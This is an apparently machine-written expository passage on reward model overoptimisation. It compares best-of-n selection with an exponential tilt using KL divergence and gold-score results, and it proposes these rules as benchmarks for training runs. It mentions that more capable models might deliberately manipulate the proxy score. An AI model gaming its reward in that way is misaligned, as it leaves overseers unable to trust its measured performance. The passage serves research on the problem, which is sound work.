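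If score and true value are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.7, best-of-1,000 raises the score by 3.24 on average and true value by 0.7 times as much, or 2.27. An exponential tilt with the same average score also raises true value by 2.27, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is 5.3 nats. If training instead shifts the score by 3.24 and leaves the distribution of true value unchanged, the divergence is 10.3 nats, almost twice as large.

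We would expect reinforcement learning to have a high divergence if training did this, but the high divergence is not proof, since harmless changes of style increase it too. The gold scores are more informative. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning and best-of-n had fairly similar gold scores at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak, so training kept most of the useful correlation in that setting. One plausible reason is that accuracy also raises the score, so training reinforces it too. However, Gao and colleagues say that their small language models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the relationship may be different for models that are.

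One can answer these objections by treating the rules as benchmarks rather than descriptions of real optimisers. The tilt reaches a given expected score with the lowest possible divergence, so one can measure how much further a training run diverged. Selection from the base distribution shows what true value to expect at a given score if the mix of options at that score stays the same. If a trained model has a lower true value than best-of-n at the same proxy score, and the scores are similarly spread, training must have made that mix worse.

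This reply justifies using the rules to interpret an experiment, but not to guarantee its outcome. Best-of-64 cannot make any answer more than 64 times as likely as before. A trained model with the same average score has no such limit, and its developers have to test it to find out which answers have become more common.
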